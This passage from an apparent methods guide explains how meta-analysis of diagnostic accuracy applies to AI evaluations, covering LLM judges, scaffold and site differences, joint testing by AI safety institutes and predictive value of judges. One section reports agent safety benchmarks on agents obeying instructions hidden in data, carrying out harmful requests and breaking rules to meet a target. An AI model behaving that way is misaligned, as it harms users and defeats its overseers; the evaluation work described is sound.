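Studies sometimes report results at several numerical thresholds. *Technical Support Document 25* (Derezea, Ades and colleagues, 2024), a guide for England's health guidance body, describes a model that uses all of these results to estimate accuracy at any threshold, including ones that no study reported. This model would suit classifiers with a fixed numerical score. It is a poor fit for LLM judges that grade harm from 1 to 10 under different prompts, because a 7 under one prompt may not mean the same as a 7 under another. The summary curve is safer for these judges because their threshold is partly implicit.

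### Confidence and prediction regions

A summary point has two kinds of uncertainty around it. A 95% *confidence region* shows how precisely the studies estimate the average sensitivity and specificity. A 95% *prediction region* shows where the true sensitivity and specificity of a new, similar study would probably fall.

On the logit scale, both are ellipses. Harbord and Whiting trace the confidence region by letting *t* run from 0 to 2π in

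logit(sensitivity) = μ_A + s_A × c × cos(t)

logit(specificity) = μ_B + s_B × c × cos(t + arccos r)

Here s_A and s_B are the standard errors of the two means, and *r* is the correlation between their estimates. The constant *c* comes from the F distribution and is 2.7 for 17 studies and 4.4 for five. For the prediction region, the analyst adds the between-study variances and covariance to those of the estimated means, then recalculates s_A, s_B and *r*. Converting the ellipse back to percentages gives the region on the ROC plot.

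For lymphangiography, the regions extend as follows.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Summary point | 67% | 84% |
| Confidence region, full extent | 58% to 76% | 72% to 91% |
| Prediction region, full extent | 42% to 85% | 29% to 99% |

A hospital about to adopt the test needs the prediction region, and so does a developer about to adopt a judge that other teams have tested. More studies would shrink the confidence region towards a point, but the prediction region would stay wide as long as true results differed between sites. Harbord and Whiting warn against reading too much into the prediction region's exact shape, which depends on assuming a normal distribution.

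### Fitting the models to few studies

To fit either model, software starts with trial values for the five parameters. For each study, it calculates how probable the observed counts are, averaged over all the true sensitivities and specificities that the trial values allow. It multiplies these probabilities across studies, then adjusts the values until the product stops rising. No formula gives the answer directly, so the result can depend on where the search starts. Harbord and Whiting start from separate fits for sensitivity and specificity. Willis, Baragilly and Coomar (2019), in *Maximum likelihood estimation based on Newton–Raphson iteration*, search a grid of starting values instead. In simulations, their two algorithms generally reached an answer more often than a standard R routine.

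A better algorithm can't make up for too little data. The three sites in the opening example supply six numbers, barely more than the model's five parameters. With few studies, the search often fails to *converge* (settle on an answer) or returns a correlation of exactly +1 or −1. A correlation of −1 means the fitted variance in accuracy is zero, and +1 means the same for threshold. Reviewers shouldn't treat either value as a finding about the test.

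Takwoingi, Guo and colleagues ran into this problem in a review of CT scans for appendicitis, with seven studies and 1,060 patients. Four of the studies had perfect specificity, and the bivariate model didn't converge. When they tried a range of fixed values for the covariance, the fit hardly changed, and zero fit about as well as the best value. The data therefore gave no reason to prefer the full model over separate models for sensitivity and specificity.

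They then compared seven models in 54 simulated scenarios with 5, 10 or 20 studies. Some models converged in as few as 13% of datasets when the disease was rare, studies were few and true accuracy didn't vary. They recommend these fallbacks.

| What the review needs | If true results vary between studies | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Summary point | Separate random-effects logistic regressions for sensitivity and specificity | The same regressions without random effects |
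| Summary curve | HSROC model with β set to zero | The same model without random effects |

Separate regressions for sensitivity and specificity usually give a summary point close to that of the full model because, unlike the simple averaging that failed at the start of this section, they work on the logit scale. On that scale, the three sites average 87% sensitivity and 87% specificity. However, separate regressions don't estimate the correlation between the two measures, so they can't provide joint confidence and prediction regions. If the thresholds differ, the summary point is still hard to interpret.

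Leaving out the random effects is riskier. In the simulations with real variation between studies, the 95% intervals from models without them contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. Takwoingi and colleagues set no minimum number of studies and advise analysts to plot the results before choosing a model.

Another option is Bayesian fitting, in which the analyst states in advance which values are plausible. Derezea and colleagues illustrate its advantages when studies are few. In one example, they use a prior that puts about 95% of its weight on between-study standard deviations below 2 on the logit scale. This limit is loose, because with an average sensitivity of 87%, a standard deviation of 2 would let true sensitivity range from 12% to 99.7% across studies. With only a few studies, the result can still depend on the prior, so the analyst should also report results under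 a different one.

Cochrane (2023) publishes code for fitting the bivariate model in the statistics program Stata. Newer methods may not change the results much. *Structural equation modelling--based meta-analytic model for diagnostic test accuracy studies* (2026) found similar pooled sensitivity and specificity to those from existing models in a set of studies on blood clots in deep veins. Checking how much the result depends on any single study is often more useful than trying a newer method. One of the 17 lymphangiography studies had a particularly strong influence on the fit because its specificity was unusually high. Refitting the model without that study would show how much the conclusion changes.

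### Pooling a single proportion

A benchmark score or attack success rate is one proportion, so it needs only half of the bivariate model:

successes at site *i* ~ Binomial(nᵢ, pᵢ)

logit(pᵢ) ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

Here pᵢ is the true rate at site *i*, μ is the average on the logit scale and τ² is the variance between sites. Suppose five sites test the same model with their own scaffolds, each on a separate random sample of 200 tasks. The model solves 55%, 62%, 66%, 70% and 74%.

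| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Add up all 1,000 tasks | 65% | 62% to 68% |
| Random effects: average site | 66% | 56% to 74% |
| Random effects: a new site | 66% | 44% to 82% |

The first interval treats the five sites as one large experiment. Sampling error explains only about a fifth of the variance between their scores on the logit scale, so this interval is much too narrow. The second is a confidence interval for the average, and the third is a prediction interval. The current Cochrane chapter on treatment reviews, *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), recommends prediction intervals as a way to present variation between studies. The prediction interval is the relevant one for an evaluator who wants to know what another team's scaffold would achieve.

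The pooled rate describes a typical site, not the mean across sites. The two are nearly equal here, but for rare events they can differ widely. If a jailbreak works 2% of the time at a typical site and τ is 1.5, the mean success rate across sites is nearly 5%, because a few sites have much higher rates. A safety report should give both rates.

If an LLM judge graded the answers, the analyst should correct each site's rate for the judge's errors and use the wider interval that results. Corrected rates can fall below zero, where the logit is undefined. The analyst can then pool the rates without the logit transformation or include the judge's error rates in the pooling model.

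### Estimates that share items, models or judges

These models all assume that the studies are independent. Medical studies usually recruit different patients, but AI teams often run the same public benchmark, so an unusually easy set of questions raises all of their scores.

Suppose ten equally capable teams each run a model on the same 100 questions, and the model answers 70% correctly. An analyst who counts 1,000 independent answers gets a margin of error of ±3 points. If the correlation between two teams' results on the same question is 0.5, the earlier formula for repeated attempts shows that the 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 182 independent ones, and the margin is ±7 points. With one team, it would be ±9 points. With 100 teams, it would still be above ±6 points, because all of them would use the same 100 questions.

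This applies when the questions represent a wider field, such as biology. If the claim is only about these 100 questions, choosing them adds no error.

To represent shared elements, the analyst gives each its own random effect:

logit(chance that judge *k* flags item *j* at site *i*) = μ + siteᵢ + itemⱼ + judgeₖ

Effects are *crossed* when every judge grades every item, and *nested* when each item belongs to only one group, as when each site writes its own questions. Repeated attempts are nested within tasks. To estimate accuracy, the analyst fits one such equation to the unsafe items for sensitivity and another to the safe items for specificity. This requires item-level data. With only published totals, the analyst can keep one estimate per benchmark or at least show how the interval changes under different assumed correlations.

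The choice of judge can affect results more than the factor under study. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested whether explanations written by language models, including GPT-4o, helped two judges, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, answer correctly. The analysis used a random effect for each item and a fixed effect for each judge. The odds of a correct answer from GPT-4o were 0.28 times those from DeepSeek-R1 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.43). If DeepSeek-R1 were right 80% of the time, GPT-4o would be right about 53% of the time. None of the types of explanation had a clear effect. Pooling studies that all used one of these judges would give consistent results that might not hold for the other.

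A fixed effect was a sensible choice for the judges, since two are too few to estimate how much judges vary in general. The data also couldn't support a more complex model in which the effect of the explanations varied across items. Item-level models can therefore have the same problem as the bivariate model when they are too complex for the data.

Errors in scores on different tasks can be correlated too. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, show that positive correlation between tasks makes an average score less certain than a calculation assuming independence would suggest. If the errors in ten equally precise task scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, perhaps because one judge graded them all, the standard error of the average is 1.7 times what it would be if the errors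 were independent.

Longjohn and colleagues also recommend Bayesian hierarchical models for benchmarks that mix large and small tasks, but their example shows how strongly priors can affect the result. Models A and B had identical scores on two tasks, with 10,000 and 20,000 questions, but on a third task with 200 questions, A got 100 right and B got 115. Resampling the questions gave an interval for A's average score minus B's that included zero (−5.9 to +1.0 points), while the Bayesian interval excluded it (−2.1 to −0.3). It excluded zero because of the priors, which put A at 50% and B at 52.5% and carried as much weight as about 4,000 answers per task. If both models had A's prior, the interval would run from about −1.0 to +0.7.

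### Comparing two judges or models

Shared items are an advantage in a comparison. Suppose judges A and B both grade the same 100 unsafe outputs. Both catch 70, only A catches 15, only B catches 5, and both miss 10. A's sensitivity is 85% and B's is 75%. The standard error of the difference between paired results is

√[b + c − (b − c)²/n]/n

where *b* and *c* are the numbers that only one judge catches and *n* is the total. Here it is 4.4 points, so the 95% interval for A's lead is about 1 to 19 points. If each judge had graded its own 100 outputs, the interval would be −1 to 21. Longjohn and colleagues give the general rule for two models with equally precise scores. A correlation of 0.5 between the scores cuts the standard error of the difference to about 70% of its value for independent scores.

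The greater benefit of pairing is that the judges are tested on the same mix of cases. The judge in the earlier spectrum example had 94% sensitivity on a test set full of blatant violations and 71% in ordinary use. If two studies had each reported one of these figures, comparing them would have shown a 23-point difference in sensitivity, even though both studies tested the same judge.

Comparisons between separate studies are *indirect*. According to Leeflang and colleagues, reviewers of treatments wouldn't accept them in this simple form, but reviewers of tests often use them because few studies compare tests directly. The review of three bipolar questionnaires included 44 studies. Eight studies compared the first questionnaire with the second, three compared the first with the third, and none compared the second with the third. In the indirect analysis of all 44 studies, the three summary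 curves crossed, so which questionnaire looked best depended on the threshold. In the eight direct comparisons, the second questionnaire had higher sensitivity and lower specificity than the first, with no evidence of a difference in overall accuracy.

Analysts make such comparisons by adding the test as a covariate, which gives each test its own average sensitivity and specificity or its own curve. This works for both direct and indirect comparisons, so readers can't tell from the output alone which kind it came from. *GRADE Guidance*, part of a widely used system for rating medical evidence, therefore rates certainty separately for the two kinds.

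Even a direct comparison can be biased. *QUADAS-C* (Yang, Mallett and colleagues, 2021) added 14 signalling questions to QUADAS-2 for studies that give every participant both tests or assign the tests at random. The University of Bristol now recommends using QUADAS-C, with some adaptation, alongside QUADAS-3. The table matches the main additions in QUADAS-C to the QUADAS-3 domains and gives AI examples.

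| Domain | What QUADAS-C adds | Example of a problem with two LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Every case gets both tests, or chance decides which one it gets | Each developer chooses transcripts for its own judge |
| Index test | Neither test influences the other or has an unfair advantage | Evaluators refine the prompt on one judge and reuse it for the other |
| Target condition | The reference standard includes neither test | One of the judges helped to produce the "true" labels |
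| Analysis | Both tests have the same reference standard, similar missing data and a suitable interval between them | One judge fails on long transcripts, which then drop out of its results only |

Every domain also includes a question about whether both tests were individually at low risk of bias. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that biases in two tests may cancel out but consider this hard to predict. A "no" therefore signals possible bias but does not automatically make the comparison high risk.

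In the international joint testing exercise, for example, annotators could look up the verdicts of both judges, Models C and D. If both judges' verdicts influenced them equally, much of the bias in the comparison of the two models would cancel. If they consulted Model C's verdicts more often, Model C would appear to agree with people more than Model D does, even if the two were equally accurate.

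QUADAS-C doesn't cover indirect comparisons, so reviewers who use them have to check whether differences in cases, labels, scaffolds or dates could explain the result. In medicine, a direct comparison may mean putting patients through a second invasive test. Running a second judge on stored transcripts is usually cheap, so AI evaluators have less excuse for relying on separate studies.

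## Why results differ between sites, scaffolds and benchmarks

Two teams can test the same model on the same benchmark and report scores ten points apart. *Heterogeneity* is the part of such differences that sampling error doesn't explain. An analyst who finds heterogeneity has to measure it, look for its causes and decide whether an average is still meaningful.

### Measuring the spread

In *Assessing variability in results in systematic reviews of diagnostic studies*, Naaktgeboren, Ochodo and colleagues (2016) suggest that reviewers of test accuracy first plot the results, judge whether they vary more than expected by chance, and estimate the variance between studies. Reviewers would then work out how much of that variance comes from different thresholds before looking for other causes.

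The five sites in the earlier example scored from 55% to 74% on 200 tasks each, which gives a between-study variance, τ², of about 0.083 on the logit scale. Few readers can interpret that number, so the analyst converts it into a prediction interval for a new site, which was 44% to 82%.

Many reviewers report Cochran's Q and I² instead. Q adds up the squared distances between each result and the weighted average, after dividing each by its sampling variance. With *k* studies and no heterogeneity, Q is *k* − 1 on average, so

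I² = [Q − (*k* − 1)]/Q

estimates the share of the variation that is not due to chance. For the five sites, Q is 18.7 and I² is 79%.

I² depends on the size of the studies. If each site had run 2,000 tasks and got the same scores, I² would be 98%, because sampling error would be smaller. The prediction interval would hardly change (42% to 84%). A rule such as "I² above 50% means too much heterogeneity" is therefore more likely to flag large studies than small ones with the same scores.

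I² is even less suitable for sensitivity and specificity, because it can't separate out the effect of thresholds. For example, the three sites that ran one LLM judge at a low, middle and high threshold might each have 200 unsafe and 200 safe outputs.

| Measure | Results at the three sites | I² |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95%, 87%, 70% | 95% |
| Specificity | 70%, 87%, 95% | 95% |
| Diagnostic odds ratio | 44, 45, 44 | 0% |

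The judge is equally accurate at every site in the first two rows, although those rows seem to show extreme inconsistency. In the last row, one site misses 5% of unsafe outputs and another misses 30%, yet accuracy appears perfectly consistent. Naaktgeboren and colleagues warn about both mistakes.

The bivariate model can separate the two kinds of variation. If σ_B² is the variance of logit specificity between sites and ρ is its correlation with logit sensitivity, the variance that remains at a fixed sensitivity is

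σ_B² × (1 − ρ²)

With a standard deviation of 0.8 and ρ of −0.8, as in the earlier example, knowing a site's sensitivity reduces the variance in specificity from 0.64 to 0.23. If average specificity is 87%, a new site's specificity would fall between about 58% and 97%, or between 72% and 94% if the site is known to have average sensitivity. Both ranges ignore uncertainty in the model's parameters. The analyst should check the sign of ρ first, because a positive correlation also shrinks the variance, but in that case thresholds are not the main cause of the differences between sites.

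Medical reviewers rarely report a prediction interval or region. Naaktgeboren and colleagues found that only 3 of 53 meta-analyses from 2012 did so, while 31 reported I² and 7 reported τ².

### Looking for causes with meta-regression

*Meta-regression* tests whether a characteristic of the studies explains their differences. For a single proportion, the analyst fits

logit(pᵢ) = μ + βxᵢ + uᵢ

where xᵢ might be 1 if site *i* gave the agent a web browser and 0 if not, and uᵢ is the variation left over. If τ² falls sharply once x is in the model, the browser may account for much of the spread. For paired measures, each characteristic needs two coefficients, one for sensitivity and one for specificity.

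The method needs many studies because the sample size is the number of studies, however many cases each one contains. Suppose two of the five sites share an irrelevant feature, such as their city. There are ten possible pairs of sites, so there is a 1 in 5 chance that these two are the best two or the worst two. An analyst who checks ten unrelated features of this kind has an 89% chance of finding at least one that seems to explain the results. A common rule of thumb is at least ten studies for each characteristic. The median review in the 2012 survey had 14 studies, enough to examine one characteristic.

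Another error is to assume that an association across studies also holds across individual cases. Suppose two sites measure a judge's sensitivity, one using longer agent transcripts than the other.

| Site | Share of transcripts that are long | Sensitivity on short ones | Sensitivity on long ones | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 80% | 60% | 76% |
| B | 80% | 95% | 85% | 87% |

At both sites, the judge has lower sensitivity on long transcripts than on short ones. Site B has more long transcripts but higher overall sensitivity, because it gave the judge better instructions. A meta-regression across sites would therefore link long transcripts to higher sensitivity. Concluding from this that the judge does better on long transcripts is what statisticians call the *ecological fallacy*, and adding more sites with the same pattern would make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

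Case-level data solve the problem because the analyst can compare long and short transcripts within each site. Naaktgeboren and colleagues consider such data the best basis for studying variability but note that they are hard to obtain in medicine. AI evaluators can often share them more easily. Case-level data don't help with features that are the same for every case at a site, such as the scaffold, so several sites have to vary those features deliberately.

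### Three institutes and one model in 2024

The first joint test by government AI safety institutes showed how much small choices matter. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on public benchmarks. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), they aimed to learn about joint testing and knew that models already scored close to the maximum on some of these benchmarks.

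One benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three institutes put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. Their scores still differed by more than 5 points, so the teams exchanged code and read each other's logs. They traced the gap to the software that extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on the length of the reasoning. A response is marked wrong if the software can't find the correct answer in it, or if the model reaches the limit before finishing its answer.

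After the teams aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American score of 96.4% and the British score of 94.8%. No statistical model could have made that correction. If an analyst had pooled the original scores, τ² would have included the effect of a software fault as if it were real variation.

The other comparison used SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for this comparison.

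| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.7 points, more than ten times the reported uncertainties. Singapore AISI doesn't define the "±" figures, but they match one standard error for the roughly 12,000 questions in the public test set. They measure how much a score would vary if the questions changed but the prompt stayed the same, so they greatly understate the uncertainty in how well Llama 3.1 does on SQuAD 2.0.

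Three sites are too few to show much about why the scores differ. The American team changed both the reasoning and the instructions, so the data can't show which change raised its score. Singapore's four worked examples may explain its 4-point lead over the UK, but so may any other difference between the two teams.

The size of the spread is also very uncertain. If the scores were a random sample from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation would run from 2.5 to 30 points, and the prediction interval for a fourth institute would run from about 54 to the maximum of 100. But the teams chose their prompts to explore the effect of prompting, so the scores weren't a random sample. The average of 77.8 also doesn't correspond to any prompt the teams used. The table above is therefore the best summary of the result.

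### Varying one setting at a time

The cybersecurity strand of the network's 2025 exercise was more systematic. Teams from the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two open-weight models, E and F, on two sets of hacking puzzles, Cybench (40 professional-level tasks) and InterCode (79 easier ones). They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, then separately varied the temperature (the randomness of the model's output), token limit, prompt and tools.

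Seah and colleagues analysed the results with HiBayES, the UK institute's framework for hierarchical Bayesian models. The version that fitted best has roughly this form:

successes on a task ~ Beta-binomial(attempts, p)

logit(p) = benchmark + task + model + tokens + tools + prompt + temperature + (temperature × model)

Tasks are nested within benchmarks, and the last term lets temperature affect the two models differently.

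The choice of benchmark had the largest effect by far. In one set of baseline runs, Model E succeeded on about 68% of InterCode attempts and 10% of Cybench attempts. Its average is 39% if the two benchmarks are weighted equally and 48% if all tasks are weighted equally. Neither average predicts its performance on any real set of tasks.

Prompts and individual tools had no significant effect on scores. The agents worked around a missing tool, for instance by running Python from the command line. But on InterCode these workarounds raised Model E's token use 13-fold and Model F's 120-fold, so removing a tool could lower scores at a site with a tight token limit. Doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens barely raised scores in these tests, although Model E hit the lower limit in 81% of its failed Cybench attempts.

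Higher temperatures significantly reduced Model E's success rate. (The report's closing recommendations name Model F instead, but its detailed results point to E.) This finding may not reflect a difference between the models themselves, because Model F ran with additional settings that restrict unlikely words and so limit the effect of temperature.

Problems with the test environment caused some of the agents' failures. A keyword search found signs of an environment bug, such as an unavailable file or service, in 13% of Model E's failed InterCode attempts and 40% of Model F's. In one task that both agents failed all ten times, the virtual machine couldn't download a file that opened normally in a web browser. In another task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py".

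These bugs could change which model scores higher. In the baseline runs above, Model E led Model F on InterCode by 68% to 57%. If every failure with signs of a bug had been a success, the rates would be about 72% and 74%. That assumption is extreme, because the affected tasks could still be solved in other ways and words like "timeout" can appear for other reasons. Still, it shows that a site's faults can affect one model more than another. An analyst who excludes a broken task should remove every attempt at it by both models, because removing only the failures would inflate the scores.

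Sites may also count success differently. Model E solved 49% of the InterCode tasks on some attempts but not others, and for Model F the figure was 57%. A site that counts a task as solved after one success in ten attempts would report a much higher score than a site that averages the attempts.

### Model or scaffold

Outside such joint exercises, each team usually uses its own software. The research group Epoch AI has catalogued where the resulting differences arise. Four common programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, use different prompts and default temperatures from 0 to 1. In Epoch AI's own tests, such changes moved one model's average score between 74% and 80%, a difference that could be due to chance with so few questions. The choice of company hosting an open-weight model can matter more, because some hosts cut answers short or return errors. On SWE-bench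 Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, changing only the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

How much of a leaderboard's spread comes from models and how much from scaffolds? Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, splits the ability of each agent on SWE-bench Verified into three parts:

ability = model + scaffold + pair

The "pair" term covers whatever the other two terms don't explain, such as a scaffold that suits one model unusually well. The variance of each term gives its share of the total variation.

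| Data | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 runs where models and scaffolds cross | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The top row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold. If a strong model runs only in its developer's scaffold, the data can't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's, so the split between them depends on the statistical assumptions. The second row keeps only models that ran in at least two scaffolds and scaffolds that ran at least two models. That leaves ten models and ten scaffolds, and the interval for the scaffold's share is still wide, from 2% to 39%.

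The 14% share still matters because the leaderboard covers models from 2023 to 2026, so the total spread is very large. The estimated standard deviation between scaffolds in that row is 0.92 on the logit scale. Moving to a scaffold one standard deviation better would raise the chance of solving a task from 50% to about 72%. This fits Epoch AI's finding that scaffolds matter a great deal for any one model.

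The pair term means that the best scaffold depends on the model. One company's agent gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result (53%) but gave GPT-4o one of its worst, 26% compared with 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds. Bulut also found two result files that did not match their reported scores. One of them marked every task as failed for a run with a reported score of 69.6%. Including the two files would have increased the pair variance more than fivefold.

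### Why more tasks may not help

Evaluators often respond to a noisy leaderboard by adding tasks. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, calculated how much this would improve 22 agent benchmarks. They define the reliability of a ranking as the share of variance that reflects lasting differences between models. With *n* tasks and *s* scaffolds, it is

M / [M + T/*n* + S/*s* + R/(*ns*)]

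where M is the variance between models, T is the variance from models being better at some tasks than others, S is the variance from models suiting some scaffolds better than others, and R is the remainder. More tasks shrink every term in the denominator except M and S/*s*, so reliability can't rise above M/(M + S/*s*).

Suppose M and T are 1, S is 0.5 and R is 3.3. Two scaffolds with 50 tasks each give a reliability of 0.77, and unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.80. Four scaffolds with 25 tasks each also need 100 runs per model but give 0.83.

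In the real data, adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10, and on the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. Rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, were much more reliable (0.94 to 0.99 across nine benchmarks, compared with 0.15 to 0.84 for models alone). The leaderboard may therefore already be reliable enough for someone buying a finished product.

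These results look less favourable to models than Bulut's. One likely reason is that most of the nine benchmarks had only two scaffolds, so the scaffold terms are very uncertain. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between rankings from two different scaffolds was 0.15, with an interval from almost 0 to 0.58.

Hardy and colleagues also found a good reason to combine benchmarks when the aim is to rank models across varied tasks. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. But this applies only to rankings. Scores were less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, so a stable ranking doesn't make an average score meaningful.

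### More variation than the usual error bars allow

Even repeated runs at one site can vary more than the binomial distribution predicts (*overdispersion*). A beta-binomial model accounts for this by letting the chance of success vary. If attempts are correlated, the variance of the number of successes is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, the factor from the earlier formula for repeated attempts. For ten attempts at a task with a 50% success rate, the standard deviation is 1.6 successes if ρ is 0 and 2.6 if ρ is 0.2.

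In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek fitted such a model to AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The model fitted both markedly better than a binomial model did. The ranking of agents hardly changed (correlation at least 0.995), but the standard methods had substantially underestimated the uncertainty. *HoF-Bench* (2026) found the same pattern in repeated searches for known software vulnerabilities. Two agents that seem clearly different under the usual error bars may therefore be tied.

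In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argue that the usual formula for error bars fails on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, the formula gives a standard error of zero for a model that answers all 30 AIME problems correctly, but by the rule of three, its true error rate could be up to about 10%.

### Rankings across benchmarks

A large number of entries doesn't guarantee much independent evidence. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scored each on six benchmarks. Differences between benchmarks accounted for 43% of the variance in scores, but they don't distort a ranking if every model takes the same tests. Who submitted the model accounted for about 9% of the variance, compared with 4% for its architecture.

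Many of the entries are also modified copies or mixtures of a few base models. Treating them as 4,000 independent studies in a meta-regression would make the intervals far too narrow.

Hardy and colleagues adjusted for these factors and ranked the models by a single general ability. Only one model in the original top 1% stayed there, though about 90% stayed in the top tenth. Part of that change may come from measuring something different rather than from noise, since a model that excels at one kind of task loses that advantage in a ranking of general ability.

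Safety benchmarks may agree even less. Li, Fung and colleagues ran twelve models on four of them (*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, May 2026). AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether they obey instructions hidden in the data they read, and ODCV-Bench tests whether they break rules to meet a target. The table gives the rate of unsafe behaviour for five of the models.

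| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Li and colleagues measured agreement among four rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 when they are random. They found a W of 0.10 (P = 0.94), so there was no sign of agreement.

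The scores in the AgentDojo column may be inverted, however. Three leading models obeyed every hidden instruction there and none on InjecAgent, which tests a similar weakness. Li and colleagues calculated the attack rate as one minus a "security" value, which would be backwards if that value already counted successful attacks. They think that capable agents follow all instructions, and they point out that the ranking was similar across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, but it would also be similar if all the scores were inverted.

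The conclusion depends heavily on the AgentDojo scores. W, recalculated from the published, rounded scores of the eleven models with complete data and corrected for ties, is about 0.19. Reversing the AgentDojo scores raises it to 0.56 (P ≈ 0.01), which is moderate agreement. InjecAgent has almost no effect on either value because ten of the eleven models scored zero on it. Anyone citing this study as proof that safety benchmarks contradict each other should first check the direction of the AgentDojo scores.

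### When to pool, split or give no summary

Heterogeneity statistics alone can't settle whether to pool. Twelve of the reviews that Naaktgeboren and colleagues examined gave no pooled result. Eight explained that the studies differed too much in patients or methods, and others cited poor quality, too few studies or different cut-offs. None cited the spread of the results. Reviewers are right to put the comparability of the studies first, because results can vary widely even when studies address the same question, and can agree by coincidence when they don't.

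The analyst should first look for faults, as the three institutes did with GSM8K, and rerun or remove the affected results. How to handle any remaining differences depends on the question, the set-ups and the number of sites.

| Situation | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The sites answer the same question with comparable set-ups, and there are at least five | A pooled estimate with its prediction interval | One model in five teams' scaffolds: 66%, with 44% to 82% for a new site |
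| A feature chosen in advance divides the results, and each group has several sites | A separate estimate for each group | Runs in a shared reference scaffold and runs in developers' own scaffolds |
| The sites answer the same question, but there are fewer than five | Each result beside its set-up | SQuAD 2.0 at three institutes |
| The results concern different target conditions, units or scales | No summary number | Harmful requests on AgentHarm and rule-breaking on ODCV-Bench |

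The minimum of five sites is a judgement rather than an established standard. With three sites, the prediction interval for SQuAD 2.0 covered nearly half the scale, and even with five it is wide. Subgroup analyses need the same caution as meta-regression. If the analyst chose the feature that defines the subgroups after seeing the results, any difference between them is only a hypothesis for the next study to test.

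A pooled average can also be the wrong figure to report when a decision depends on a cut-off. If a developer treats a model as dangerous once it solves 70% of the tasks, the average of 66% falls below the cut-off even though two of the five scaffolds reached it. The developer should then report the best result from a credible scaffold, because a capable attacker wouldn't choose an average scaffold.

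## What a positive or a clean result says about a deployed system

A developer who runs an LLM judge on live traffic needs to know how likely a flagged output is to be unsafe. This is the judge's positive predictive value, which changes with prevalence:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity grades 10,000 outputs.

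| Prevalence of unsafe outputs | Unsafe outputs flagged | Safe outputs flagged | Flags that are right | Cleared outputs that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,700 | 350 | 89% | 95.7% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% | 99.99% |

The judge's error rates are the same in every row. At 1% prevalence there are 99 safe outputs for every unsafe one, so a 5% false-alarm rate produces more than five false flags for each true one. If a developer measured the 89% on a test set and then deployed the judge at that prevalence, most of the flagged outputs its reviewers read would be safe.

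The last column can make the judge look more reliable than it is. The judge misses one unsafe output in ten. At 1% prevalence, 99.9% of the outputs it clears are safe, largely because 99% of all outputs were safe before it graded any.

At 1% prevalence, the judge would need a specificity of about 99.1% for half of its flags to be right. A second check on flagged outputs also helps, because each flag multiplies the odds that an output is a true case by 0.90/0.05 = 18. Flags from two equally good judges would therefore raise a 1% probability to 77% if their false alarms are independent.

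### Weighting failure rates by real use

A benchmark's overall failure rate depends on how many prompts its designers wrote for each kind of harm, which may have little to do with how often people ask for it. Yu and colleagues propose a correction for each category:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

Their example uses Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates on AIR 2024, a benchmark of harmful requests. The shares come from WildChat, a public set of about a million chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024.

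| Category | Refusal rate | Requests per million | Answered per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 7,900 | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 59,300 | 11,500 |

(The paper's main text swaps the refusal rates and results for violence and sexual content, so the table above follows its appendix.) The refusal rates differ by at most 17 points, but the estimated number of answered requests differs about a thousandfold.

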